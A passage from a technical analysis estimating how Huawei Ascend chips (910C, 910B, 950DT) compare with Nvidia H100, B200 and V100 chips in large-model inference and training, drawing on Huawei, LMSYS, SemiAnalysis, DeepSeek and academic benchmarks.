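The controlled figures agree much more closely. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the SGLang team, describes the H100 runs and converts DeepSeek's profile into throughput. DeepSeek's H800s have 6% higher throughput than SGLang's H100s in prefill (with ideal balancing for SGLang) and 7% higher in decode, although the H800 has slower links. Better software must account for at least some of that lead, so a difference of several percent between the 910C and either baseline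 may be weak evidence about the chips.

### Do the test conditions favor Huawei?

The batch sizes put the 910C at a disadvantage, because it served 96 requests per chip while both Nvidia baselines served 128. The smaller batch kept Huawei's time per token at 49.4 milliseconds. The paper lists 50.2 milliseconds for DeepSeek's profile and 55.6 for SGLang, both over the limit that Huawei set itself. Dividing batch size by throughput reproduces Huawei's time exactly, but gives slightly longer times for the baselines, 55 and 59 milliseconds.

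The 910C had room for 128 requests of this length, since Zuo and colleagues used that batch size in another experiment. Extending the line through their results at 24 and 96 requests gives about 60 milliseconds and 2,120 tokens per second at 128. On that rough estimate, the decode ratio would rise to 0.98 against SGLang and 0.91 against DeepSeek's profile.

Uneven use of the experts lowers each system's prefill throughput by about 15%, so the ratio is 0.90 whether both systems have ideal balancing or neither does. Zuo and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's profile reflects nearly ideal balancing, in which case 0.85 is a better comparison than 0.72.

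The decode figures also depend on an assumption about speculative tokens. With multi-token prediction, the model guesses one extra token per step and checks it in the next. Huawei and LMSYS both assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right, so each step yields 1.7 tokens on average. On the 910C with 96 requests, checking the guesses made each layer of the model take 44% longer, which leaves a net gain of about 18%. A different acceptance rate would change both teams' throughput by the same proportion, so the ratio between them would still be 0.89. But the 910C's 5% lead over DeepSeek's live service would disappear if fewer than about 62% of Huawei's guesses were right.

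A bigger problem is that the H100 figure of 2,172 is partly simulated. LMSYS had not yet fully combined multi-token prediction with its way of spreading the model over many chips, so it imitated the effect by doubling the batch, halving the stored context and adding dummy programs that slowed the attention step to the speed in DeepSeek's profile. LMSYS also ran the H100s without multi-token prediction, on 2,000-token inputs, and got 2,785 tokens per second per chip. The 910C reached 2,360 with 2,048-token prompts, a ratio of 0.85. But the H100s were serving 256 requests each, and their users waited about 92 milliseconds per token, against 47 on the 910C. A 50-millisecond limit would have forced the H100s to use smaller batches, which would probably have raised the ratio.

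Comparing INT8 with FP8 looks fair, because the model's scores hardly changed. Zuo and colleagues ran 16 benchmarks, and INT8 scored higher than DeepSeek's public service on five and lower on eleven. Its largest deficit was 0.73 points, on a test of factual questions in Chinese. It scored higher on both mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 (79.0 against 78.1) and CNMO 2024 (78.0 against 76.7). The team ran each competition 32 times to reduce the effect of chance. On three of the benchmarks, another language model graded both versions.

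### Kernels and the supernode

In both prefill and decode, the 910C's performance relative to the H100 is higher than the 0.76 ratio of their peak compute, and by about the same amount. Higher memory bandwidth can't be the main reason, because it would help decode much more than prefill. The 910C must be using a larger share of its peak compute than the H100 does.

The attention kernels don't explain it. When arithmetic is the limit, Huawei's attention kernel in this system reached 65.4% of a die's peak, about the same share as DeepSeek's on an H800. Huawei's INT8 matrix multiplications reached 77% to 83% of peak while drawing only 195 to 327 GB/s from memory, but the paper has no comparable Nvidia measurement, so they don't give a ratio. The complete system uses a much smaller share of the chip's peak than these kernels do. At two operations per active parameter, the 910C's 5,655 tokens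 per second take about 418 trillion operations per second, or 28% of its 8-bit peak. The H100's 6,288 tokens per second take 23.5% of its peak. On both chips, most of the peak is lost to running attention at higher precision, moving tokens between chips and waiting for the busiest experts.

The Ascend system has a clear advantage in moving tokens. Zuo and colleagues timed the two exchanges that a mixture-of-experts layer needs, with 256 workers and 128 tokens per worker. Sending tokens to their experts took 152 microseconds on the CloudMatrix384 and 194 on H800s. Collecting the results took 149 microseconds on the CloudMatrix384 and 360 on H800s. Each worker was one die of a two-die 910C or a whole H800, so each 910C moved twice as many tokens as an H800 in less time.

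Nvidia users can hide much of this delay by splitting a batch in two and computing on one half while the other is in transit. LMSYS gained 35% in decode this way. Huawei gained only 9.4% with 96 requests, because its network left less delay to hide. Huawei's prefill throughput was also up to 1.52 times as high when the chips fetched stored prompt results over the supernode's own links instead of the ordinary data centre network.

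The ratio of 0.9 is therefore for a 910C in a supernode against an H100 in an eight-chip server connected to others by InfiniBand, a standard cluster network. A 910C in an ordinary server would probably do worse. Huawei's engineers compare the CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's rack-sized system, the GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 newer Blackwell chips. Tan (2025), in *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, gives peaks of 300 PFLOP/s for the CloudMatrix384 and 180 PFLOP/s for the NVL72, so one 910C has 0.31 times the peak performance of one Blackwell chip.

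The ratio is the same for decode. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 7,583 tokens per second per Blackwell chip on 2,000-token inputs in June 2025, the month of Huawei's paper. The 910C's 2,360 is 0.31 of that. By September, LMSYS had raised the Blackwell figure to 9,087 with the experts in FP8 and 13,386 with the experts in a 4-bit format, which lowers the ratio to 0.26 and 0.18. The 910C figure dates from June, so part of the fall may reflect three more months of work on Nvidia's side.

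### What a tighter time limit costs

| Prompt and answer, tokens | Tokens/s per 910C | Requests per 910C | Time per token, ms (limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 and 256 | 538 | 8 | 14.9 (15) |
| 4,096 and 256 | 974 | 24 | 24.6 (30) |
| 4,096 and 256 | 1,943 | 96 | 49.4 (50) |
| 2,048 and 256 | 2,360 | 112 | 47.4 (50) |
| 1,024 and 1,024 | 2,733 | 128 | 46.8 (50) |

The 910C has to cut its batch from 96 requests to 8 to answer each user more than three times as fast, which reduces its throughput by 72%. Nvidia's H100 also loses throughput when it has to answer each user faster. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, a benchmark page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a peak of 1,376 tokens per second per H100 across all configurations. That falls to 74 on prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 when each user must receive 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds.

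Those prompts are twice as long as Huawei's and the software differs, so dividing 538 by 74 would be meaningless. Zuo and colleagues give no Nvidia figure for the 15-millisecond limit. Their ratio of 0.89 applies to a service that allows about 50 milliseconds per token. With small batches, fixed delays between chips take up more of each step, which should favor the supernode, but this is a guess until someone tests both systems under the same tight limit.

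### The figure of 60%

A lower figure for the 910C, 60% of an H100's inference performance, was circulating months before Huawei's paper and still is. TechPowerUp's *Reports Suggest DeepSeek Running Inference on Huawei Ascend 910C AI GPUs* (2025) recounts that in late January 2025 Alexander Doria, a language-model enthusiast, posted that DeepSeek was running inference on the 910C. News sites were reporting the 60% figure by early February. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* credits it to DeepSeek researchers but doesn't name a model, number format, batch size or time limit.

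The reports all trace back to AGI Hunt, a Chinese outlet that publishes on the messaging service WeChat. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* cites the technology sites Tom's Hardware and Wccftech, which both relied on AGI Hunt. Qi, writing in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard*, also cites AGI Hunt.

The only person any of them names is Yuchen Jin. Tom's Hardware and TrendForce both say he is from DeepSeek, but he was co-founder and chief technology officer of Hyperbolic (Hyperbolic, 2024), a San Francisco company that rents out GPUs (Fortune, 2024). The figure seems to have started as a post by Jin on X about developers' experience with the chip. On that evidence, it is a second-hand impression from outside DeepSeek, and citing it as a DeepSeek benchmark would be misleading.

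The 60% figure may have been roughly right for its date. XPU.pub, which refers to "since-deleted" DeepSeek reports, says it is in line with the ratio of the two chips' 16-bit peaks, but that relies on a low estimate of the 910C's peak. The peaks now known give a ratio of 0.76. The press reports also say that hand-tuning would improve the 910C's performance, and Huawei's engineers did a great deal of it before June. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 in a few months is therefore possible, but it can't be checked without a test setup for the first number.

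The same reports can't establish that the 910C is better at inference than at training, though they are a common source of that idea. They include an inference figure without its test conditions, and Jin's remark about training concerned the reliability of Chinese chips over long runs and included no speed.

People have repeated the 60% figure anyway. In ChinAI's *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, Yao Xin, the head of the Chinese cloud company PPIO, presents it as a test result from DeepSeek researchers. In 2026, Tom's Hardware was still attributing it to "earlier DeepSeek testing".

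### The 910B

The available evidence for the 910B is about prices. TechPowerUp relays a newspaper report that SiliconFlow, Huawei's partner in the June paper, was serving DeepSeek models on 910Bs for one yuan per million input tokens and four yuan per million output tokens. Prices reflect margins and competition as well as speed, so they can't be converted into a performance ratio.

The 910C results allow a rough estimate for the 910B, whose peak performance is 0.28 to 0.40 of an H100's, depending on the variant. If the 910B also achieved 1.18 times as much inference performance per unit of peak as an H100, its inference performance would be 0.33 to 0.47 of an H100's. This estimate is probably too high, because some of the 910C's advantage came from the supernode's network, and the 910B has at most half the 910C's memory for holding a batch.

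## Independent tests and field reports of Ascend inference

No one outside Huawei appears to have published a matched inference test of a 910C against an H100, so Huawei's ratio of about 0.9 still has no independent check. Outsiders have published an account of how hard Ascend chips were to use in July 2026, some close studies of the newer Ascend 950, and a matched test of the 950DT against Nvidia's B200. These reports give some idea of how far an ordinary user might fall short of Huawei's figure.

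### Two models on a server in Shenzhen

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes getting two jobs to run on a server with 16 Ascend 910 devices at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Both jobs used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model. In one, an 8-bit version (about 300 GB) graded twenty other language models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each model. In the other, a 16-bit version (about 540 GB), joined to an image-processing component, was tested on two exams with picture-based questions.

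The paper doesn't name the chip variant. Each device had 64 GB of memory, which fits either a 910B or one die of a 910C, so the server may have held sixteen 910Bs or eight 910Cs. This uncertainty matters for any per-chip figure but little for the lessons about software.

Neither job ran on the software as shipped. Yu had to make twelve patches to vLLM-Ascend, the plug-in that lets the serving program vLLM run on Huawei's chips. Some bugs stopped the program from starting, while others appeared only with the first real request because the warm-up had used different code. Another bug corrupted the model's values without giving an error. When the model's layers were split between two groups of devices, the plug-in merged several streams of intermediate results into one at the boundary. After the patches, the image model scored at least as well as a reference version on the same exams, so the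 finished system worked correctly.

Yu had to give up speed to get correct results. For the image job, Yu turned off a feature that divides a prompt's tokens among the devices and a fused kernel that handles communication between experts, because both failed on image inputs. That job also ran without graph capture, which records a series of operations and replays it with little overhead. Graph capture worked in the text job, but it is marked experimental in the software. The safest setup for the text job also left out multi-token prediction, which had raised decode throughput by about 18% in Huawei's own tests of the 910C.

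Under sustained load, the devices sometimes failed with memory-address errors inside their kernels, which killed the serving process. A separate program checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary, and each cold start took several minutes. The paper gives no failure count. Even six restarts a day at ten minutes each would take up only 4% of the day, so the faults probably reduced throughput less than the missing features did.

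The most striking result was that throughput in the text job peaked at about four request streams and then fell sharply. At six streams, dozens of requests were waiting and each stream's throughput had fallen roughly fivefold. In Huawei's tests, the 910C's throughput kept rising up to 96 requests per chip, but the two counts aren't comparable. Each stream presumably carried many requests, since dozens were waiting at only six streams even though the software allowed up to 128 sequences at once.

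Yu blames the low ceiling on Huawei's scheduler and operator library, which in Yu's view gain less from batching than Nvidia's software does. That is plausible, but the study includes no Nvidia run of either job, so it gives no inference ratio. Yu also describes the speed measurements as coarse observations, made on one server with one version of the plug-in. Both models used features that were new to the plug-in, and a simpler model would probably have caused less trouble.

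### Traces and microbenchmarks of the Ascend 950

SemiAnalysis published two articles on Huawei's newer chips in 2026. In one, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) measured the throughput of DeepSeek's V4 model on Nvidia and AMD chips. For Huawei's 950DT, they analyzed a trace, a timeline of the operations a chip carries out, but published no throughput figures. The trace covers three decode steps of V4-Flash across 16 worker processes.

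The trace shows well-organized software. Calculations for the shared expert, which processes every token, overlapped entirely with the other experts' work, and a small processor on the chip scheduled the attention step without delaying the main cores. The 950DTs also used fused communication kernels, the type of feature that failed in the image job in Shenzhen. Huawei's software evidently worked well on a text model its engineers had prepared for, which is consistent with its failing on an unusual combination of features.

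The results for the other chips show that a ratio can go out of date within weeks. Shan and colleagues found that B200 throughput rose by a factor of about 1.7 in the six weeks after V4's release, through software alone. AMD's MI355X was barely usable at first and improved more than a hundredfold in about a month. Comparing an Ascend result from release day with a B200 result from six weeks later would give an Ascend-to-B200 ratio about 40% too low.

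They also say that Huawei's engineers publish the time per decode step, which users divide by the number of tokens they expect each step to yield. At 1.7 tokens per step, a 50-millisecond step means 29 milliseconds per token. Mistaking one figure for the other would distort a performance ratio by a factor of 1.7.

In June, Shan and colleagues said they already had Huawei performance figures and planned to compare Huawei's chips with the H200 and B200 in a single test setup. That comparison isn't among the articles SemiAnalysis listed from the start of October to 12 November.

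Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, measured a Huawei chip directly, a 950PR with 28 matrix cores. In one test, a chain of dependent memory reads had a latency of about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 blocks of work, 182 with 56 blocks and 391 with 64. The jump between 56 and 64 blocks suggests that the chip has 56 vector cores, so any further blocks have to wait for a second turn. They used other timings to sort the cores into two dies. These measurements of latency and layout don't show how many tokens per second the chip can serve.

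Few of these results carry over to the 910C, because the 950 has a new instruction set, as Tom's Hardware notes, and a dedicated engine for communication between chips. The finding that carries over best is that one product name can cover many variants. Shan and Patel report that Huawei sorts its dies and memory stacks by quality and pairs weaker dies with weaker memory, so the 950PR and 950DT come in many variants, as the 910B does.

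### DeepSeek's test of the 950DT against the B200

The best outside comparison comes from DeepSeek, which serves its models on both makes of chip. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released its serving program, DeepInfer, in October. DeepSeek has also published throughput curves for the 950DT and the B200 with identical settings. Both setups spread the model's experts over 64 chips, used about 130,000 tokens of context per request, and predicted three tokens ahead with 75% acceptance. The values are approximate because a columnist read them off the charts for *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体. The speeds per user below are throughput divided by the number of requests.

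| Requests per chip | 950DT, tokens/s | B200, tokens/s | 950DT ÷ B200 | Per user on 950DT, tokens/s | Per user on B200, tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 0.93 | 338 | 363 |
| 16 | 4,700 | 5,600 | 0.84 | 294 | 350 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 0.65 | 213 | 328 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 0.47 | 131 | 280 |
| 128 | 9,150 | 23,800 | 0.38 | 71 | 186 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 0.36 | 39 | 108 |

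The columnist concludes that no one can say how far the Ascend chip trails without specifying the number of concurrent requests. That is true when both chips serve the same number of requests, but at 64 requests each, a B200 user receives text more than twice as fast as a 950DT user. A company content with the 950DT's speed of 131 tokens per second per user could put more requests on each B200. Interpolation between the last two rows suggests that each B200 would then produce about 26,500 tokens per second in total, which would lower the ratio of the 950DT's throughput to the B200's from 0.47 to 0.32.

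The same calculation for the three faster 950DT speeds, from 213 to 338 tokens per second, gives ratios between 0.30 and 0.32. At equal speed per user, the 950DT therefore delivers roughly 0.3 times the throughput of a B200 across this range. The 0.93 in the top row is high mostly because the B200 was underused. Huawei's comparison of the 910C with the H100 largely avoids this problem because the time per token was about the same on both chips.

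In prefill, each 950DT processed 29,900 to 31,900 tokens per second and each B200 79,500 to 87,500, so the 950DT's throughput was consistently about 0.37 times the B200's. Its peak compute in 8-bit floating point is a much smaller fraction of the B200's, 0.18 by 钛媒体's figures or 0.22 if the 950DT's peak is 1,000 TFLOP/s. The 950DT therefore did more work per unit of peak compute than the B200, as the 910C did compared with its Nvidia rival in Huawei's tests.

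Figures from DeepSeek's live service are similar. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that each 950DT earns 117.9 yuan an hour at 80% load, while an unnamed competing chip, which the reporter believes is the B200 or GB200, earns 318.1. If both chips handle the same mix of traffic at the same prices, revenue is a fair proxy for work done, and the 950DT does about 0.37 times as much work as the competing chip.

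The live service differs from the test in its use of caching. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that 97.2% of input tokens came from a cache of earlier results. Excluding cached tokens, each 950DT processed about 26,000 input tokens per second, 13% less than the lowest figure in the test. Users received 138 tokens per second, from which 钛媒体 infers about 64 requests per chip, though DeepSeek hasn't published that number.

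DeepSeek works closely with Huawei and isn't a neutral tester, but a ratio of about a third is unfavorable to Huawei. That ratio can't be assumed to hold for the 910C and the H100, whose specifications are much closer to each other. 赵 notes that DeepSeek's code requires an Ascend 950 or an Nvidia chip of the B200's generation, so others can't simply repeat the test on the older chips.

### Public benchmarks and published recipes

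SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, which summarises its public InferenceX benchmark with data to 22 July 2026, covers four Nvidia systems and one from AMD, but no Ascend chip. In August, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* announced additions only from Nvidia, Google and AMD. Huawei had not submitted the Ascend 950 to MLPerf, the main industry-wide benchmark suite, by June 2026, according to Spheron (2026), a vendor's blog.

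Spheron's throughput figures for the Ascend 950 are projections from memory bandwidth. For a single request to Llama 3.3 70B in FP8, it projects about 200 tokens per second. At the 1.4 TB/s it assumes, one chip could read the model's 70 GB of weights only 20 times a second, so it couldn't reach that figure if it had to read all the weights for each token, as ordinary decoding does. The assumed bandwidth is also far below the 950DT's.

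The most useful outside source on the 910C is the set of tested configurations in the documentation for SGLang, the serving program used for the H100 figures in Huawei's comparison. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash in INT8, SGLang lists 8-card and 16-card setups with a target of 50 milliseconds per token on prompts of 8,000 tokens. Its recipes for DeepSeek-R1 use 8 to 32 cards and take 41 to 50 milliseconds per token. With 32 cards and prompts of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 takes 26 milliseconds per token in a low-latency setup and 107 in a high-throughput one. The summary tables give time per token but not tokens per second per card, so they can't be used to calculate a performance ratio with Nvidia's chips. But the configurations show that a 910C owner in 2026 could start from a setup that someone else had already tuned.

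### Expert teams and ordinary users

The only ratio of 910C to H100 inference performance from outside Huawei is the second-hand 60% that Tom's Hardware and others reported in early 2025, so independent evidence doesn't support any measured range. Huawei's ratio of 0.9 is still believable for an expert team with a supernode, since DeepSeek's engineers also got more from an Ascend chip than its peak compute would suggest. However, their result supports Huawei's ratio only by analogy, because it comes from a different pair of chips.

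A user without specialist engineers would probably get less, and Huawei's own data allow a rough guess at how much. If the user has to turn off multi-token prediction on the 910C while H100 users keep it, losing that 18% gain lowers the decode ratio from 0.89 to about 0.75. If the user keeps multi-token prediction but can't reliably run more than 24 requests per chip, the 910C produces 974 tokens per second, or 0.45 of the H100's 2,172, though each person gets answers about twice as fast. A ratio of 0.45 to 0.75 is therefore a reasonable guess, but no one has measured it.

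How long such a gap lasts depends on how much expert work becomes public. According to 钛媒体, DeepSeek says its released code is at most 5% slower overall than the version it uses internally, because it lacks one hand-tuned routine. Someone who runs DeepSeek's models on 950DTs can therefore come close to expert performance without writing kernels. That code would not have helped with the server in Shenzhen, whose chips were a generation older.

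## Training experiments that run the same model on both makes of chip

Few teams have trained the same model on both makes of chip and published the results. The most useful comparison comes from He and colleagues, from Chinese universities and the company ModelBest. In September 2026 they reported training a language model with 1 billion parameters on two H100s and on two Ascend 910 devices. By their figures, an Ascend device delivered a little under 0.3 times the performance of an H100. Nearly all of that gap comes from the Ascend's lower peak performance, because the software used nearly the same share of peak performance on both chips.

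### MiniCPM5 on two chips of each make

He and colleagues wanted to know whether AI coding agents could write faster training software than the general-purpose frameworks that most teams use. Comparing chips was not their aim. Their system, ForgeTrain, gives an agent an empty code repository and a standard framework as a reference. The reference is Megatron-LM for Nvidia chips and Huawei's MindSpeed for this model on Ascend. The agent must first reproduce the reference's results bit for bit. It may then restructure the program in any way that makes it faster, as long as the model trains equally well. The finished program can only train one model on one kind of machine.

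The team did this for seven combinations of model and chip, but only one model, MiniCPM5 1B, ran on both makes of chip. Its two versions have the same layers and dimensions, and both runs used BF16 and batches of 80 sequences of 4,096 tokens, with a full copy of the model on each chip.

| Training software | H100 MFU | Ascend MFU | Ascend ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard framework | 48.5% | 40.2% | 0.83 |
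| Written by AI agents | 50.8% | 46.4% | 0.91 |

The agents' program was 15% faster than the standard framework on the Ascend devices and 5% faster on the H100s. About half of the original difference in utilization therefore came from Huawei's standard software, and an agent could remove that half without changing the hardware.

### From utilization to a training ratio

To turn the relative utilizations of 0.83 and 0.91 into training ratios, multiply them by the Ascend peak divided by the H100 peak.

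He and colleagues don't state either chip's peak throughput, but the H100's can be calculated from their kernel timings. One attention kernel performed about 859 billion operations in 1.90 milliseconds, or 452 TFLOP/s, which they report as 45.7% of peak. The peak is therefore 989 TFLOP/s, the usual figure for the SXM version.

The Ascend peak is harder to establish because the exact chip has to be inferred, and the best clue is the 20-core setting in the team's code. The device was probably a 910B3 or 910B4, which both have 20 cores. The original Ascend 910 has 32, according to *SGEMM-cube*. Zuo and colleagues count 24 on a 910C die, and a kernel could run on 20 of those, but it would leave a sixth of them idle.

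For a 910B3 with a peak of 313 TFLOP/s, the calculation for the agents' software goes like this:

1. The Ascend device delivers 46.4% of 313, or 145 TFLOP/s.
2. The H100 delivers 50.8% of 989, or 502 TFLOP/s.
3. The training ratio is 145 ÷ 502, or 0.29.

Multiplying the relative utilization of 0.91 by the ratio of peaks, 0.32, gives the same answer. Each token of this model takes 7.94 billion operations, so the two speeds correspond to about 18,300 and 63,300 tokens per second. Other assumptions about the device give these ratios:

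| Assumed Ascend device | Peak, TFLOP/s | Ratio, standard software | Ratio, agents' software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910B4 | 280 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 910B3, matrix units only | 295 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 910B3, all units | 313 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| One die of a 910C | 353–376 | 0.30–0.32 | 0.33–0.35 |

If both chips had used the same share of their peaks, a 910B3 would have trained at 0.32 of an H100's speed. With the agents' software it trained at 0.29, so its lower peak accounts for 68 percentage points of the gap and its lower utilization for only 3. The two effects would be closer in size for a 910C, whose peak is about 0.76 of an H100's. If its utilization relative to an H100's were the same as the 910B3's, it would train at 0.69 of an H100's speed with the agents' software or 0.63 with the standard frameworks.

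### How well the two runs match

Two differences between the runs probably held the Ascend chip back. One was the micro-batch, the number of sequences a chip processes at once, which was 2 on the Ascend chip and 4 on the H100. Smaller micro-batches split the work into more passes, which adds fixed delays. When Sun and colleagues cut the micro-batch from 2 to 1 on 16 Ascend devices, each training step took 62% longer. Their mixture-of-experts model had 128 experts and many more small operations to launch than MiniCPM5, so the slowdown in the MiniCPM5 run was surely much smaller.

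The Ascend run also used a different optimizer, Muon. An optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Muon performs extra matrix multiplications that don't count toward MFU, but by a rough calculation they add only 1% to 2% to the arithmetic in a batch of this size.

A third problem affects only the standard-software figure. According to the paper's main text, the team counted operations the same way for both programs, but an appendix notes that nobody has verified this for MindSpeed's log. If MindSpeed counts the full attention calculation rather than only the necessary half, its 40.2% should be about 35%, and the ratio for a 910B3 falls from 0.26 to 0.23. The agents' programs use the same count on both chips, so their ratio of 0.29 is more reliable.

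He and colleagues also ran the model on 32 Ascend devices, where MindSpeed reached 33.6% MFU and the agents' program 37.0%. After 48,000 steps, the final losses were 1.3227 and 1.3226, so the faster program trained the model just as well. Utilization was well below the two-device figures, but some of the agents' shortfall may come from an earlier version of their program. A smaller model, with 130 million parameters, reached 24.9% in the long run and 30.6% in the performance test, both on two devices.

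MindSpeed's drop from 40.2% to 33.6% between 2 and 32 devices, a loss of 16%, is a better measure of how much utilization falls as chips are added. There is no matching H100 run, but Megatron-LM's utilization on a similar model with half a billion parameters fell by 8% between 2 and 16 chips. If MiniCPM5 had lost the same 8% on H100s, relative utilization with standard software would be about 0.76 at 32 chips, down from 0.83 at two. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that utilization falls somewhat more on the Ascend chip than on the H100, even at this modest scale.

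### What better software did for the 910C

Sun and colleagues compared two training systems on the same 910Cs, but did not train on Nvidia chips. They trained a dense model of about 7 billion parameters on 64 chips (128 dies) for 1,000 steps. A version of Megatron reached 35.65% MFU, and their own system, HyperParallel-FSDP, reached 48.02%. Their system cut the time per step from 6.19 to 4.61 seconds, raising throughput by 34%. They ran each system once, so the exact gain is uncertain, but it is much larger than the difference in utilization between the two makes in He and colleagues' test.

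A second experiment, on 16 dies, shows one reason software can waste so much time on these chips. PyTorch's standard method for splitting a model among chips sent most of its data in blocks whose length wasn't a multiple of 512 bytes. These unaligned blocks travelled at 51 GB/s, half the 102 GB/s that aligned blocks reached. HyperParallel-FSDP avoided nearly all the unaligned transfers and some of the copying around them, and the time chips spent waiting for data fell from 917 to 255 milliseconds per step.

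The 7-billion-parameter run also allows a rough estimate for the 910C, because He and colleagues trained a dense model of similar size, MiniCPM4 8B, on eight H100s. The 910C figures below use Sun and colleagues' peak of 706 TFLOP/s per chip.

| Software | 910C, TFLOP/s | H100, TFLOP/s | 910C ÷ H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Megatron | 252 | 482 | 0.52 |
| Specially optimized | 339 | 506 | 0.67 |

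These runs used different models, and the 910Cs were spread over eight servers while there were only eight H100s, which probably lowers the ratio. However, both teams counted only the necessary half of the attention calculation. The optimized ratio of 0.67 is also close to the 0.69 obtained by applying MiniCPM5's relative utilization to a 910C. Huawei's inference ratio of about 0.9 likewise came from expert-tuned software, so the fairest estimate of the divergence between inference and training is 0.9 ÷ 0.67, or about 1.3.

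### Eight 910B3s against eight V100s

In *LM-SimBench*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on eight 910B3s and on eight V100s, and varied how the chips divided the work. The V100 is a much older Nvidia chip, from 2017, with a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s. They were testing programs that predict training speed, and they wanted to see whether results from one make of chip could guide choices on the other. In the layouts below, each copy of the model is split across a group of chips, which must exchange results within every layer.

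| Model | Layout on eight chips | V100, seconds per step | 910B3, seconds per step | 910B3 ÷ V100 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 copies, each on 2 chips | 6.40 | 3.93 | 1.63 |
| 0.6B | 2 copies, each on 4 chips | 6.69 | 6.11 | 1.09 |
| 0.6B | 1 copy on 8 chips | 9.06 | 11.39 | 0.80 |
| 1.7B | 2 copies, each on 4 chips | 8.85 | 6.42 | 1.38 |
| 1.7B | 1 copy on 8 chips | 10.75 | 12.09 | 0.89 |

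Across all 26 matched layouts, the ratio ranged from 0.70 to 1.78. With the fastest layout for each chip, the 910B3 was about 1.6 times as fast as the V100 on both models. On individual matrix multiplications, it was typically 2.8 times as fast, slightly more than its advantage in peak compute. It lost much of that lead elsewhere. In a typical layout, the 910B3s spent 28% to 30% of their time waiting for communication, compared with 11% to 17% for the V100s.

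Both chips ran far below their peak speed at these settings, so the comparison mostly measures overhead. He and colleagues' formula gives about 5 billion operations per token for Qwen3-0.6B, so the 910B3 delivered about 21 TFLOP/s in its best layout (7% of its peak) and the V100 about 13 TFLOP/s (10%). An H100 reached 42% of its peak on the same model in He and colleagues' test, which used a micro-batch of 10, while Dong and colleagues used 1.

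The software settings also favored the Ascend chip. Dong and colleagues enabled fused kernels, which combine several operations into one, on the 910B3 but not on the V100. The V100s trained in FP16 and the 910B3s in BF16.

This experiment can't give an exchange rate against the H100, because nobody ran an H100 under the same settings and newer Nvidia chips differ from the V100 in much more than peak compute. The V100 comparison can still show whether one speed ratio describes a pair of chips across different layouts, or ways of dividing the same work. Dong and colleagues tested this by taking the median ratio from all layouts but one and using it to predict the V100's time for the remaining layout from the 910B3's time. The predictions were off by about 22% on average for both models, and statistically they did worse than guessing the average V100 time in every case. That is a poor result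 for a fixed exchange rate, although a competent operator would avoid the worst layouts.

### Other pairs, and what small runs leave out

*TrainBridge* (2026), a study of AI agents that adapt GPU training programs to Ascend chips, compares the 910C directly with the H100. Its tests include training Qwen3-0.6B for 2,000 steps on eight chips of each make, a small vision-language model on eight of each and an image classifier on one of each. For the two language models, the optimized Ascend program must end with a validation loss within 0.01 of the first working version's. This design is better than comparing MFU because the ratio of measured training times doesn't depend on an assumed peak compute. Using that ratio as an exchange rate still requires knowing whether "eight 910Cs" means eight packages or eight dies.

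*ETH* (2026) also covers both makes, using A100s for Nvidia, but it compares methods of dividing work among different types of chip. Its Ascend cluster combines 910B2s, 910B3s and 910B4s, so even a single installation may need several ratings.

The matched tests leave out much of what makes large training runs difficult. MiniCPM5 fits on one chip, so the two chips had to exchange only gradients and updated parameters. A model that needs dozens of chips also has to send intermediate results between them, and Dong and colleagues' layouts show how quickly this can reduce the Ascend chip's performance. Short tests on a few chips also give little evidence about breakdowns.

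The evidence also has a gap for mixture-of-experts models. Sun and colleagues trained one with 505 billion parameters on 384 910Cs at 19.1% utilization, and the chips spent 31.4% of their time waiting for communication. Utilization on such models can also be low on Nvidia chips. On eight H100s, He and colleagues' 16-billion-parameter model reached only 23.5% with Megatron-LM and 27.6% with the agents' program. The two models differ too much in size for these percentages to give a performance ratio.

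Finally, the MiniCPM5 runs used BF16 on both makes of chip, although the H100 can also use FP8. If FP8 made an H100 1.43 times as fast, as in the earlier worked example, the 910B3's training ratio would fall from 0.29 to 0.20 and the rough figure for the 910C from 0.67 to 0.47. With the inference ratio still at 0.9, the 910C's divergence would be about 1.9 instead of 1.3.

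## Large training runs on Ascend clusters

Several Chinese teams have trained very large models on thousands of Ascend chips. The chips' speed relative to Nvidia's is hard to establish because no one has published the same large run on comparable clusters of both makes. The closest Nvidia counterpart for the mixture-of-experts runs is DeepSeek's training of V3 on H800s. Compared with that run, a 910B delivered about one sixth of an H800's training performance. Estimates for the 910C range from about 0.25 to 0.75, mostly depending on how well engineers had tuned the software.

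| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Chips | MFU before tuning | MFU after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion (all) | 8,192, probably 910Bs | about 43% | over 52% |
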